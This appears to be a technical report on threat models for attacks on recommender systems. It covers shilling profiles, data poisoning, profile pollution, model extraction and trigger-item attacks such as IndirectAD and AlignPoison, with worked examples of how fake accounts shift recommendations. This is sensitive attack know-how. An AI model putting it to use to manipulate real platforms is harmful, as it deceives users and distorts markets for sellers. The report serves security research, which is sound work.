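# Threat models for attacks on recommender systems when access is limited and training is costly

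## What recommender systems learn from and how they are attacked

A recommender system is the part of an online service that chooses a few items to show each user from a catalogue too large to browse. YouTube uses one to suggest videos and Amazon to suggest products. The system learns from interactions, which are records of what users do with items, such as clicks, views, purchases and ratings. Anyone who can open an account can produce false interactions. A seller may do so to get a product recommended to more people, or a rival's product to fewer. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Recommendation*, trace the first research on such manipulation to 2002.

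An outsider's success in attacking a recommender system depends on how much of the system they can observe, how much data they can add, and what resources they need to plan the attack. Security researchers state their assumptions about these factors in a threat model, which describes an attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker can observe and change.

### From a table of interactions to a list

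A recommender system learns from a table with a row for every user and a column for every item. A filled cell holds a rating or, on services that only log behaviour, a mark that the user clicked or bought the item. Most cells are empty. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the recommender's job as estimating the empty cells. The recommender predicts a score for each item the user has not yet rated, sorts these items by score and shows the K highest. Users normally see this top-K list without the scores.

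Neighbourhood methods work on the table directly. A user-based method finds the rows most similar to Alice's and predicts her rating of an item from those neighbours' ratings. An item-based method compares columns and recommends items rated in a similar pattern to items Alice already likes. Neither trains a model in the usual sense, so a new row can affect recommendations as soon as the system recomputes its similarities.

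Matrix factorisation assumes that a small number of hidden factors explains most of the ratings table. It gives each user u a short list of numbers p_u and each item i a list q_i of the same length, and predicts the rating as their dot product, p_u · q_i. Training adjusts these numbers to minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and recorded ratings over the filled cells. Every user who rated an item influences its q_i, so fake users can shift the item's position for real users they have nothing in common with, but only after the operator retrains the model.

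Both methods ignore the order of events, whereas a sequential model takes a user's history as an ordered series and predicts what comes next. A well-known example is SASRec, from *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (2018), which uses self-attention to weight earlier items according to how they relate to one another. *Sequential Recommendation via Stochastic Self-Attention* (2022) describes the usual preparation, in which the system cuts each history to a fixed length by dropping the oldest items. A user's history is both training data and the input from which the trained model computes that user's next list, so changing the history can alter the list without any further training.

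Generative models, the newest of the four kinds, produce an item's identifier piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence. *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) introduced this scheme as TIGER. A text encoder first turns an item's title, price, brand and category into a vector. A second component finds the nearest of 256 reference vectors, records its number, subtracts that reference vector from the item's vector, and repeats the search twice on what remains. The result is a code such as (7, 1, 4). If two items get the same code, a fourth number separates them, as in (7, 1, 4, 0) and (7, 1, 4, 1). Similar items tend to share their first numbers.

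The model then reads a user's history as a string of such codes and generates the code of the next item. *MLPs are Efficient Distilled Generative Recommenders* (2026) gives the probability of a four-part code as a product in which each part depends on the parts before it:

p(c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄ | history) = p(c₁ | history) × p(c₂ | c₁, history) × p(c₃ | c₁, c₂, history) × p(c₄ | c₁, c₂, c₃, history)

Beam search keeps the most probable partial codes at each step. The system then translates the best complete codes back into items, which form the top-K list.

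Large services have traditionally used a chain of models, in which a retrieval stage picks candidates and a ranking stage orders them. Generative models have begun to replace some or all of that chain. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a single generative model that handled about a quarter of all requests in the main sections of the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, and *PLUM* (2025) reports a launched system at YouTube that retrieves videos by their codes. Attack research has lagged behind. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, still tested on matrix factorisation and two autoencoders, and Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *AlignPoison*, found that attacks on end-to-end generative recommenders were still little explored in October 2026.

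### What one fake user can do

The lecture slides *Attacks on collaborative recommender systems* give a very small example. Four real users and Alice have rated items on a scale of 1 to 5, but Alice has not rated the target item. The last column gives the correlation between each user's ratings and Alice's on items 1 to 4. The correlation approaches 1 when two people rate the same items above and below their own averages.

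| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Target item | Correlation with Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | ? | |
| User 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | −0.54 |
| User 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.68 |
| User 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | −0.72 |
| User 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | −0.02 |
| Fake user | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.87 |

Suppose the recommender predicts Alice's rating by copying the rating of the user most similar to her. Without the last row, that user is User 2, and the predicted rating for the target is 2. Adding the last row makes the fake user the most similar and raises the prediction to 5. The fake user is similar to Alice because of its ratings for items 1 to 4. If it had rated only the target, it would have no rated items in common with her, and the recommender would not use it. Researchers call these supporting ratings filler items. They also make the account look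 more ordinary.

The example favours the attacker, who knows Alice's ratings and competes with only four real users. *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, 2005) works through a similar table with seven real users and five fake ones. The attack raised the prediction for the target from 0.0 to 1.0, the full range of the scale. Consulting three neighbours instead of one did not help, since two of the three were fake. No attacker reaches a ratio of five fake users to seven real ones on a large service. The same attack failed against an item-based recommender, because it made the target's column even less similar to the columns of Alice's favourite items. The attacker would have to build different profiles for that method.

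Generative models are also sensitive to how fake histories are constructed. Zhang and colleagues let fake histories make up 1% of the training data. When each consisted of random items followed by the target, the target's presence in ten-item recommendation lists rose by 0.1 percentage points on a dataset of industrial products from Amazon. When they placed one chosen popular item, the trigger, directly before the target in every fake history, the rise was 43.3 points, measured over test histories that end with the trigger. On a dataset of short videos, the same change increased the rise from 1.3 to 9.8 points, so the size of the effect varies a good deal with the data.

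### Poisoning, pollution and extraction

All the examples so far are data poisoning, in which the attacker adds false interactions to the training data. The attack takes effect when the operator next trains the model or, for a neighbourhood method, recomputes its similarities. The retraining interval is the time between the arrival of new data and its effect on the deployed model. "Shilling" is an older name for poisoning through fake profiles. Many authors use the two words interchangeably, but here shilling means only the rule-based versions, such as giving the target the top rating and other items typical ratings.

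Profile pollution changes a recommender's input without changing the model. The attacker adds items to a real person's history, and that person's recommendations change at once. *Take This Personally* (Xing, Meng and colleagues, 2013) demonstrated this on YouTube, Amazon and Google, where visiting a prepared web page was enough to put false activity into the visitor's history. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (Yue, He and colleagues, 2021) describes pollution as a search for extra items z that raise the target's exposure in f(x + z), where x is one user's history and f is the unchanged model. In the same notation, poisoning leaves real users' histories unchanged and replaces f with a new model f′, trained on real and fake users together. Pollution is quicker, but it requires access to other people's accounts, which is why Nguyen and colleagues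 consider it hard to scale.

Not all papers use the terms this way. *Potent but Stealthy* (Su, Nan and colleagues, 2025) uses "profile pollution" for small edits to real users' histories that take effect only once the model has trained on them. This report classifies such edits as data poisoning carried out through existing accounts.

In model extraction, also called model stealing, the attacker submits histories to the recommender, records the lists it returns, and trains a separate model to reproduce them. This changes nothing on the platform. The copy may be valuable in itself, but more often in this literature the attacker uses it as a surrogate model, a stand-in for the deployed recommender (the victim model), to plan poisoning or pollution in private, as Yue and colleagues did. The plan's success depends on transfer, the degree to which an attack that works on the surrogate also works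 on the victim.

### Goals and the hit rate

Most attackers in the literature want to promote a particular item so that more users see it. Others want to demote an item so that fewer users see it. Older papers call these "push" and "nuke" attacks. A third possible goal is to make the recommendations worse in general. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, associate this goal with competitors of the platform, and promotion and demotion with individual vendors. Cheng and colleagues consider general degradation rare in practice and mainly useful for testing how robust a model is.

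Attackers' real aims can be more specific than these labels. Burke and colleagues describe an author who wants a book recommended to readers of its genre ahead of the genre's other books. Getting the book into the list achieves little if its rivals are all there too. Zhang and colleagues study conditional promotion, where the target should appear only after the user has looked at a certain popular item. Sellers might well prefer this, and it barely shows up in overall statistics.

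The usual measure of promotion is the hit rate:

HR@K = (real users whose top-K list contains the target item) ÷ (real users evaluated)

Early studies often reported how far an attack moved an item's predicted rating. Burke and colleagues, following earlier work by Lam and Riedl, point out that a higher predicted rating changes nothing for the user if the item still doesn't make the visible list. The hit rate counts only items that appear in that list, but it ignores their position, so Mao and colleagues add measures that give more credit to higher ranks.

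Hit rates from different papers can rarely be compared directly. On Amazon book data, with fake users equal to 0.1% of real ones, Mao and colleagues reached an HR@20 of 1.14% against matrix factorisation, where the closest comparable method reached zero. The 43.3 points reported by Zhang and colleagues are not directly comparable, because they cover only histories that already end with the trigger item. An attacker's overall gain is the share of users with such histories multiplied by the success rate among them, and the 43.3 points describe only the second factor. HR is also used to measure recommendation quality, as how often the list contains the item a user actually chose next.

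### The parts of a threat model

A usable threat model for a recommender specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, read access, write access and budget. Knowledge is what the attacker has before starting, such as the type of model, its parameters, the item catalogue or some of the training data. Read access is what the attacker can observe of the running system, and write access is what the attacker can change in it. The budget limits both kinds of access. A query budget limits how often the attacker can ask for recommendations, and an injection budget limits the number of fake users and their interactions, often stated as a share of real users. Wang and colleagues add the need to avoid detection, which in practice shrinks the budget further.

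| Work | Goal | Knowledge | Read access | Write access | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | Show chosen content to particular people | Published descriptions of the service, plus experiments | Recommendations to the attacker's own accounts | Histories of real users | No fixed limit |
| Yue and colleagues | Copy the model, then promote an item | Catalogue and, in the main setting, type of model | Ranked list for any submitted history | Histories of real users, or fake users | Fixed number of queries |
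| Mao and colleagues | Promote an item within a group of users | Part of the training data, or similar public data | None required | New accounts that click or buy | At most 0.1% of users |
| Zhang and colleagues | Promote an item after a chosen popular one | Catalogue | Top-K list for any submitted history | Fake histories | About 1% of histories or less |

The last three works all describe their setting as a black box, which means only that the attacker cannot see the model's parameters. The table shows how much the settings can differ in other ways.

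The first of this report's two constraints is limited access. An outsider sees only short recommendation lists without scores and can change only a small fraction of the training data. Some published attacks assume more access. *Spattack* (2025) criticises earlier methods for giving the attacker the complete interaction history, and *Attacks and Detections in Recommender Systems* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds that researchers still do not fully understand what attackers can do.

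The second constraint is the price of training. Wang and colleagues write poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another:

choose fake data D′ to maximise the attack's success under θ\*, where θ\* = the parameters that minimise the recommender's error on D and D′ together

D is the real data. The inner problem is an entire training run, so in principle testing each candidate for D′ requires training a new model. The attacker cannot train the victim model and has to train a surrogate instead. Operators also face the computational burden of training whenever they update a model, and researchers face it for each attack, defence and dataset they compare. The models are also growing. TIGER had about 13 million parameters in 2023, while the recommender that Zhang and colleagues attacked in 2026 used a language model with 1.5 billion. Academic tests therefore tend to stay small. MovieLens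 1M, one of the standard datasets, has about 6,000 users, so an injection budget of 0.05% comes to three fake accounts.

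## What the attacker knows about the system and its data

Knowledge of a recommender has at least six parts, and an attacker may have any combination of them. For example, a publisher who wants an online bookshop to recommend its novel can see the shop's catalogue, bestseller lists and customer reviews without knowing what model the shop runs. Another attacker may know the model well from a paper by the shop's engineers but have none of the shop's data. A threat model that grants "limited knowledge" fits both attackers.

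| Part | Example | How an outsider might learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | The shop uses matrix factorisation | Company publications, or a guess |
| Parameters | The learned numbers p_u and q_i | No ordinary route |
| Individual interactions | Alice gave this novel five stars | Public review pages, if the site has them |
| Item popularity | This novel has 2,300 ratings with a mean of 4.1 | Product pages and bestseller lists |
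| Item catalogue | The shop sells this novel and files it under horror | Browsing |
| Output lists | The shop recommends this novel to people who liked those three | Opening an account and looking |

An attacker facing a black-box victim model does not know its parameters or, usually, its algorithm, but may know any of the other four parts. Individual interactions are the most valuable of these, because an attacker who has them can train a surrogate model on the victim model's own data. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who does not know the architecture of the victim's neural network and has to assume one. This is a black box in the usual sense, but by default the paper's threat model still gives the attacker the complete table of ratings, which is all the data the victim model learned from.

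Huang and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that ratings on Amazon and Yelp are public, so an attacker could collect them with a crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically. Aiolli, Conti and colleagues disagree in *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems* (2022), arguing that most published attacks assume access to the full ratings table, which no real attacker has. Large sites make automated visitors solve CAPTCHAs and may ban their addresses, so a complete crawl is expensive or impossible. Many recommenders also learn from clicks and views, which a crawler can't collect because sites don't show them to other customers.

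### Fake profiles built by rule

The early attacks relied on summary statistics. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004), Lam and Riedl assumed an attacker who could not see the ratings table but could learn broad facts about it. They described attacks along six dimensions: intent, targets, required knowledge, cost, dependence on a particular algorithm, and how easily the operator can detect the attack. Cost included the effort of obtaining the knowledge. In *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2005), Mobasher, Burke and colleagues separated this "knowledge cost" from "execution cost", the effort of entering the profiles and ratings, and looked for attacks that kept both low.

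All of these attacks build their profiles to the same plan. The rating that a fake user v gives to item i is:

r(v, i) = the highest rating, if i is the target

r(v, i) = the highest rating, if i is a selected item

r(v, i) = a rating set by a rule, if i is a filler item

r(v, i) = blank, for every other item

The attacker chooses selected items for a property such as popularity and usually picks filler items at random. Four well-known attacks differ only in which selected items they use and how they rate filler items.

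| Attack | Selected items | Ratings of filler items | Required knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Random draws around the mean of all ratings | Mean and spread of all ratings |
| Bandwagon | A few bestsellers | As in the random attack | The same, plus the names of some bestsellers |
| Segment | Items that a particular audience likes | The lowest rating | The names of some of these items |
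| Average | None | Random draws around each item's own mean | The mean rating of every filler item |

Lam and Riedl introduced the random and average attacks, and Mobasher and colleagues developed the segment attack. For a bandwagon attack, the attacker needs to know only the rough level of the site's ratings and which items are bestsellers, which newspapers and shops advertise. A segment attack takes a little more thought about the audience but also requires no private data. For an average attack, the attacker needs the average rating of each filler item. Lam and Riedl considered this realistic because MovieLens, the film recommender their group runs, showed users the average ratings, as did the Internet Movie Database.

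Suppose the target is a new horror film, ratings run from 1 to 5, and the mean of all ratings is 3.6. The table shows one fake profile for each attack. The films and their averages are invented.

| | Target | Blockbuster | Horror classic A | Horror classic B | Popular drama | Unpopular comedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real average | none yet | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Random | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
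| Bandwagon | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Segment | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

A user-based recommender looks for people whose ratings rise and fall with Alice's. Most people like the drama better than the comedy, and the fake profile in the average attack rates them in the same order. Across the five supporting films, its ratings have a correlation of 0.96 with the real averages. The random profile's correlation is −0.30, but another random draw could just as easily have produced a positive one. The bandwagon profile keeps the random ratings and changes only the blockbuster's. So many real users have rated the blockbuster, often highly, that the profile shares at least one rated film with most of them.

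An item-based recommender compares columns instead. Mobasher and colleagues used a common measure in which the similarity of items i and j grows with the sum, over all users u, of

(r(u, i) − u's mean) × (r(u, j) − u's mean)

The segment profile above has a mean of 3. It adds (5 − 3) × (5 − 3) = 4 to the sum for the target and each horror classic, and (5 − 3) × (1 − 3) = −4 to the sum for the target and each of the other films. The average profile has a mean of 4 and rates both classics 4, so it adds nothing to the target's similarity with them. Someone who loves horror films is therefore likely to be shown the target after a segment attack. The average attack does little to make this happen, even though it needs more data.

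The term "segment attack" has changed meaning. In an earlier 2005 paper, Burke and colleagues used "segmented attack" for promoting one item while demoting its competitors. They found this hard to do with one set of profiles, because a fake user who gives low ratings to a genre's favourites no longer resembles the genre's fans. The later version drops the demotion, and its fake users rate the favourites highly to resemble those fans.

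### What extra knowledge gained the attacker

Lam and Riedl tested the random and average attacks on about a million ratings by 7,463 MovieLens users. They promoted 22 films, from unreleased titles to long-standing favourites, and measured how much their predicted ratings rose on the five-point scale.

| Fake users | Attack | Rise with a user-based recommender | Rise with an item-based recommender |
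|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Random | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 25 | Average | 1.03 | 0.36 |
| 100 | Random | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 100 | Average | 1.30 | 0.47 |

Against the user-based recommender, 25 fake users built from item averages moved the predictions further than 100 built without them, so an attacker who knew the averages needed fewer accounts. The advantage was smaller in the lists that users would see. Lam and Riedl looked at the top 40, because half of all MovieLens searches ended within the first 40 films, and found that 25 fake users with item averages did only slightly better than 50 without. The strongest attack, with 100 fake users built from item averages, still raised the number of target films in the average user's top 40 from 0.57 to about eleven, out of 22.

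The item-based recommender resisted the attacks much better, and extra knowledge did not clearly help the attacker. With 100 fake users, the average attack raised predictions for the target films more than the random attack did, but it put fewer of those films into the top 40. Under either attack, a top-40 list contained less than one target film on average. Lam and Riedl also repeated some tests on the user-based recommender with 500 neighbours instead of 20. The results hardly changed, so an attacker would have gained little from knowing that setting.

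These attacks required little knowledge but many ratings. Each fake user rated every film in the catalogue, so 100 of them added about 340,000 ratings, a third as many as all the real users had given. Lam and Riedl acknowledged that an operator could easily identify such accounts by their number of ratings.

Later work, in 2005, showed that attackers could succeed with less knowledge. Robin Burke, Bamshad Mobasher and Runa Bhaumik studied attackers with limited knowledge, and Mobasher and colleagues summarise the results. Against a user-based recommender, the average attack worked just as well when the fake users rated only a small subset of the items, so the attacker needed only those items' average ratings. The bandwagon attack performed about as well as the average attack without using any item averages. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, also found that attacks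 could succeed with very little knowledge of the domain.

The segment attack was meant for item-based recommenders, against which the bandwagon and average attacks were not effective. Mobasher and colleagues tested it on a smaller MovieLens dataset with 943 users. They targeted horror fans, defined as users who had given at least 4 out of 5 to any three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. The attack had a modest effect on users in general and a much larger one on the horror fans. The effect also grew with the number of these films that users liked, from one to three. A second test with Harrison Ford films gave similar results.

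In *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues found that, on the same dataset, about ten fake users raised an item-based recommender's predictions for the horror fans by 0.6 points. An average film needed a rise of 1.4 points to reach the top of the scale. The attacker had read two public lists of popular horror films and knew nothing about any individual user.

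Knowing the algorithm could be worth more than knowing the data. Burke, O'Mahony and Hurley (2015), in *Robust Collaborative Recommendation*, describe a "popular attack" that exploits the formula of a standard user-based recommender:

Alice's predicted rating = Alice's mean + the weighted average, over her neighbours v, of (v's rating of the target − v's mean)

The weights are the neighbours' correlations with Alice. Since correlation ignores how high or low a person's ratings are overall, a fake user can give 2 to the better-liked popular films and 1 to the others and still correlate well with real people. If half the films get each rating, the fake user's mean is about 1.5, and a 5 for the target is 3.5 points above it. In an average attack with a mean of 3.6, a 5 is only 1.4 points above the mean.

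With fake users equal to 2% of real ones, or about 19 accounts, the popular attack put the target item in the top ten for 65% of users. The average attack reached 3% with profiles of the same length, and a third method, which queried the recommender for suitable items, reached 34%. The popular attack requires knowing only which films are popular and roughly which of them people prefer, so nearly all of its advantage comes from the formula the recommender uses to measure similarity and combine ratings. A recommender with a different formula would not give the attack the same advantage.

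The opposite extreme is an attacker who knows individual users in detail. In a favourite-item attack, the fake users give top ratings to the films that one person likes. Mobasher and colleagues report that this works against both user-based and item-based recommenders, but they consider it impractical because the attacker has to know each victim's tastes and build new profiles for each one. A sampling attack copies the complete profiles of real users and adds a high rating for the target item. Researchers have used both attacks mainly to find out how much harm a very well-informed attacker could do.

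All these rules depend on users giving ratings. On a service that records only clicks and purchases, an attacker cannot copy an item's average rating or give a low rating to a filler item. Burke and colleagues noted that such data contains no clear negatives, since users do not necessarily dislike the pages they give less attention. The attacker can choose only which items to click and in what order, and item popularity becomes the most useful public statistic.

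### Attacks built from part of the data

An attacker who has collected some real interactions knows more than a few averages but less than the full table. Aiolli and colleagues simulated this attacker on seven public datasets, from FilmTrust with 1,507 users to Netflix with 480,188. They assumed that each item had a web page showing who had rated it, and that each user had a page showing what they had rated. The attacker's crawler started from the target and could visit only a small share of the pages.

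Choosing the next page at random worked badly. Visiting the pages with the most links known so far worked far better, because a popular film's page could reveal thousands of ratings. On the smaller datasets, visiting at most a tenth of the pages in this order usually uncovered more than 60% of all ratings. Ranking pages by their true number of ratings worked even better. This is possible on sites such as Booking.com, which show the number of reviews in their search results.

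Aiolli and colleagues then tested whether the collected ratings identified the same neighbours as the full data. For a given user or item, they compared the k most similar ones in each:

overlap = (neighbours found in both the crawled and the full data) ÷ k

At best, the overlap reached 90% on a small dataset and 65% on a mid-sized one. On MovieLens 1M, with a thousandth of the pages visited, the overlap for users was only a few per cent. Each of these figures is an average over just five users or items. A competitor could still learn something about a small site's customers this way, which Aiolli and colleagues regard as a threat in itself.

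The crawled data was much less useful for shilling. Aiolli and colleagues tested random, average, bandwagon and sampling attacks on a neighbourhood recommender that consulted 40 neighbours, with a moderately popular item as the target. The attacker visited 0.5% of the pages, which the researchers thought generous, and added fake users equal to 5% of the real ones. On FilmTrust, which is small and dense, the attacks succeeded with every crawling method except random visits. On BookCrossing, where users had rated only 0.28% of the possible user–item pairs, none of the attacks worked. On the larger datasets, every attack that used crawled data failed.

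In the reported tests, the attacks raised the target's average predicted rating by about one point, but this usually did not bring the target into the top ten.

The one advantage of using real profiles was that they made the fake users harder to detect. On MovieLens 1M, two standard statistical checks caught at most 10% of the sampling attack's fake users, compared with at least 84% for every other attack. This held whether the attacker had the full data or only the crawled part.

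Huang and colleagues attacked a neural recommender that combines matrix factorisation with a deeper network. They chose the fake users' ratings to maximise the target item's hit rate, within limits on the number of fake users and the number of items each could rate.

Trying every combination is impossible, so this attack trains a surrogate model on the known ratings and adjusts it to imitate a recommender that has already been compromised. It then uses the surrogate's predictions for each fake user to help choose filler items associated with success, whereas the rule-based attacks fill most of a profile at random.

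On MovieLens 1M, with fake users equal to 5% of real ones, the attack reached a hit rate of 0.0099 when the attacker had all the ratings and 0.0092, about 7% lower, when the attacker had only 30% of them. In a separate test on a smaller dataset, where the attacker did not know the network's architecture, the attack still made the recommender show random targets to about 5.5 times more users than before.

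An attacker who lacks data from the target system may also use data from elsewhere. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data*, trained an attack model on public data from other recommender systems. The model learned general patterns in how users and items are linked, without needing examples of successful attacks. They then adjusted it with a small, easily accessible part of the target system's data and used it to build fake profiles. The attack outperformed the strongest earlier ones in their experiments.

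The table below compares eight attacks. It omits parameters and output lists, because none of these attacks starts from them.

| Attack | Algorithm | Individual interactions | Popularity and ratings | Catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Not needed | None | Mean and spread of all ratings | Items to rate |
| Bandwagon | Not needed | None | The same, plus some bestsellers | Items to rate |
| Segment | Not needed, but designed for item-based methods | None | What one audience likes | Items to rate and their genre |
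| Average | Not needed | None | Mean of each filler item | Items to rate |
| Popular | Formula of a user-based method | None | Popular items and which of them people prefer | Popular items |
| Sampling | Not needed | Complete profiles of some real users | Not needed | Not needed |
| Huang and colleagues | Network architecture, or a guess at it | All ratings, or 30% in one test | Contained in the ratings | Contained in the ratings |
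| Zeng and colleagues | Little needed | A small part, plus public data from other services | Contained in the data | Contained in the data |

All the attacks except the popular attack could be called "black box", but the data they need ranges from a single mean to every rating on the service.

### Why the crawling study and the optimised attack disagree

Aiolli and colleagues concluded that partial data is usually too little for a successful attack, but Huang and colleagues found that their attack remained effective with partial data. Much of the disagreement comes from what they count as success. Among the 6,040 users of MovieLens 1M, a hit rate of 0.0099 means that about 60 real people saw the target, and reaching them took about 300 fake accounts. Huang and colleagues call the attack effective because its hit rate was about 1.2 times that of the best earlier attack, or roughly ten more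 people. Aiolli and colleagues asked whether the target often reached users' top ten, and an attack that reached 1% of users would hardly have changed their conclusion.

The same caution applies to the larger multiples. On a music dataset from Last.fm, Huang and colleagues made the recommender show unpopular target items to about 52.6 times more users. But hardly anyone sees an unpopular item before an attack, so even a large multiple may leave it with a small audience.

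The attackers also had different amounts of data, but the gap is smaller than the two percentages suggest. The crawler visited 0.5% of the pages, but a page can contain thousands of ratings, so it may have collected far more than 0.5% of the ratings. Its sample was also uneven because it found the popular items first. An attacker with 30% of the ratings has a different sample, and there is no simple way to convert one percentage to the other.

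How the attackers used their data probably matters more. The rule-based attacks reduce a crawl to a few averages or copy some profiles from it. Once these averages are roughly right, more data adds little, and the attack still has no way to identify which filler items would help the target most. A surrogate model can learn this from patterns that recur across many users. Such patterns remain detectable when most individual ratings are missing, which would explain why the hit rate fell so little. Zeng and colleagues rely on the same idea when they learn part of the pattern from other services. But Aiolli and colleagues tested no optimised attack, and they attacked a neighbourhood recommender, while Huang and colleagues attacked a neural one. Comparing the two studies therefore cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the victim.

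The remaining difference is scale. The largest MovieLens dataset that Huang and colleagues used had a million ratings, while the crawl-based attacks failed on datasets with up to a hundred million. Missing knowledge cannot be the only reason they failed, because Aiolli and colleagues also built profiles from the complete BookCrossing ratings, and those did not move the target into the top ten either, with fake users equal to 5% of the real ones.

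## How many fake users a large dataset demands

Aiolli and colleagues let their attackers add fake accounts equal to 5% of real users, which came to about 24,000 accounts on the Netflix data. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) describes 1% as the common setting and gives each fake user at most as many interactions as the average real user has. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) also sets the budget as a share of real users, with the same limit on interactions.

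A percentage doesn't show how many accounts the attacker has to run. The first two rows below use the datasets of Mao and colleagues, and the two platforms are invented.

| | Real users | Interactions per user | Fake users at 1% | Fake interactions at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 6,040 | 132 | 60 | 7,900 |
| Amazon books | 21,965 | 8 | 220 | 1,700 |
| Large shop | 100 million | 8 | 1 million | 8 million |
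| Large video service | 100 million | 132 | 1 million | 132 million |

One person could plausibly manage 60 accounts, but not a million. The fake users' interactions add to the cost, especially if the recommender learns from purchases. Eight million purchases at $10 each would cost the attacker $80 million.

The share of accounts can also understate the size of an attack when fake profiles are long. Lam and Riedl's 100 fake users had very long profiles but were only 1.3% of all users. Limiting fake profiles to the average length prevents this, because fake users who make up 1% of accounts then add at most about 1% of the interactions.

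Longer profiles do not always help the attacker. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, attacks grew stronger with more fake users but not consistently with more interactions per fake user, possibly because the extra items add noise. *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) studies attacks that make a recommender less fair. On music data from Last.fm, its attack worked best with 20 fake profiles, a medium number, and 300 interactions per profile, close to the average for real users.

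### Overtaking the tenth item

A budget stated as a share implies that an attacker needs more accounts on a larger platform. For some recommenders this is false. Suppose a shop's page for a tent lists ten products under "customers also viewed". The shop counts how many users have viewed both the tent and each other product, and it shows the ten products with the highest counts. The tenth has 40 viewers in common with the tent, and the attacker's lantern has 3. Each fake user who views both the tent and the lantern adds one to the lantern's count, so the attacker needs:

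fake users = tenth item's count − target's count + 1 = 40 − 3 + 1 = 38

This formula does not include the platform's size. The same 38 accounts put the lantern on the tent's page whether they are 0.6% of 6,040 customers or 0.00004% of 100 million.

The number of accounts the attacker needs depends on whether the tenth item's count grows with the platform. If the shop attracts ten times as many customers with the same interests, the counts rise to about 400 and 30, and the attacker needs 371 accounts, which is almost the same share as before. If the shop instead grows by selling kitchenware to people who never look at tents, 38 accounts are still enough.

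The attacker can also choose a product less popular than the tent. The tenth item on its list will probably have a lower count, but fewer people will see the list. A fake user can promote the lantern on several pages at once by viewing many products. However, this also raises the counts between those products, which then compete with the lantern for the ten places.

### When a larger platform dilutes the attack

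A fixed number of fake users has less effect as real data grows. This dilution depends partly on how the recommender treats empty cells in its table. The matrix factorisation described earlier trains only on filled cells, so users who have never rated the target don't directly influence its numbers, q_i. The fake users compete mainly with the target's real raters, and a new item may have very few of those even on a large platform.

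Recommenders that learn from clicks often use the empty cells too. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, describe a common version called WRMF, which minimises the sum, over all users u and all items i, of

w(u, i) × (x(u, i) − p_u · q_i)²

plus a term that keeps the numbers small. Here x is 1 if the user clicked the item and 0 otherwise, and w gives clicks more weight than empty cells. In one of their tests, a click had 20 times the weight of an empty cell. Every real user who has not clicked the target therefore pulls its score slightly towards zero. At that weighting, 60 fake clicks count as much as 1,200 empty cells. That is a fifth of the target's column in MovieLens 1M, but almost nothing in a column of 100 million. Rival items have empty cells as well, but they gain real clicks as the platform grows.

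Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, proved that dilution holds for a class of recommenders they call linear. A linear recommender's predictions are a weighted mixture of what it would learn from the honest data alone and what it would learn from the fake data alone. As a user rates more products, the mixture gives more weight to whichever source predicted those ratings better. This limits the average distortion of the predictions:

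distortion ≤ (1/n) × ln(1 / (1 − r))

where r is the fake share of the data and n is the number of products the user has already rated. When r is small, the right-hand side is close to r/n, so the limit shrinks in proportion to the fake share. In Yan and Van Roy's example, a recommender predicts 80% of like-or-dislike ratings correctly and attackers supply 10% of the data. For users who have rated at least 21 products, accuracy stays at 75% or above. By the same formula, attackers who supply 1% of the data could lower accuracy by at most about 1.5 percentage points.

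This guarantee does not hold for nearest-neighbour methods. When Yan and Van Roy tested one on Netflix ratings, its distortion far exceeded the limit. The guarantee also covers only the average distortion over many products, which barely changes when an attacker promotes just one of thousands.

### Promoting a linked item

Mao and colleagues tried to lower the necessary share of fake users with a method they call IndirectAD. Suppose an attacker wants to promote an obscure book to crime readers. Getting it into their recommendations directly is hard because it has little connection with anything they read. A suitable crime novel, called the trigger item, is already much closer to their tastes, so a few fake users can move it further up. If the same fake users also choose the obscure book, the recommender learns to associate the two, and the obscure book rises as well. Zhang and colleagues'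 attack on generative recommenders uses a trigger similarly, but the order of the items matters in their attack.

The attacker trains a surrogate WRMF model on half of the users. For each possible trigger item, the attacker runs one short round of optimisation, measures how much easier the item becomes to recommend to the chosen audience, and picks the item with the largest improvement. The attacker then creates fake users with both the trigger and the target in their histories, and repeatedly adjusts their other items while retraining the surrogate. By default, the optimisation weights promoting the target and promoting the trigger equally.

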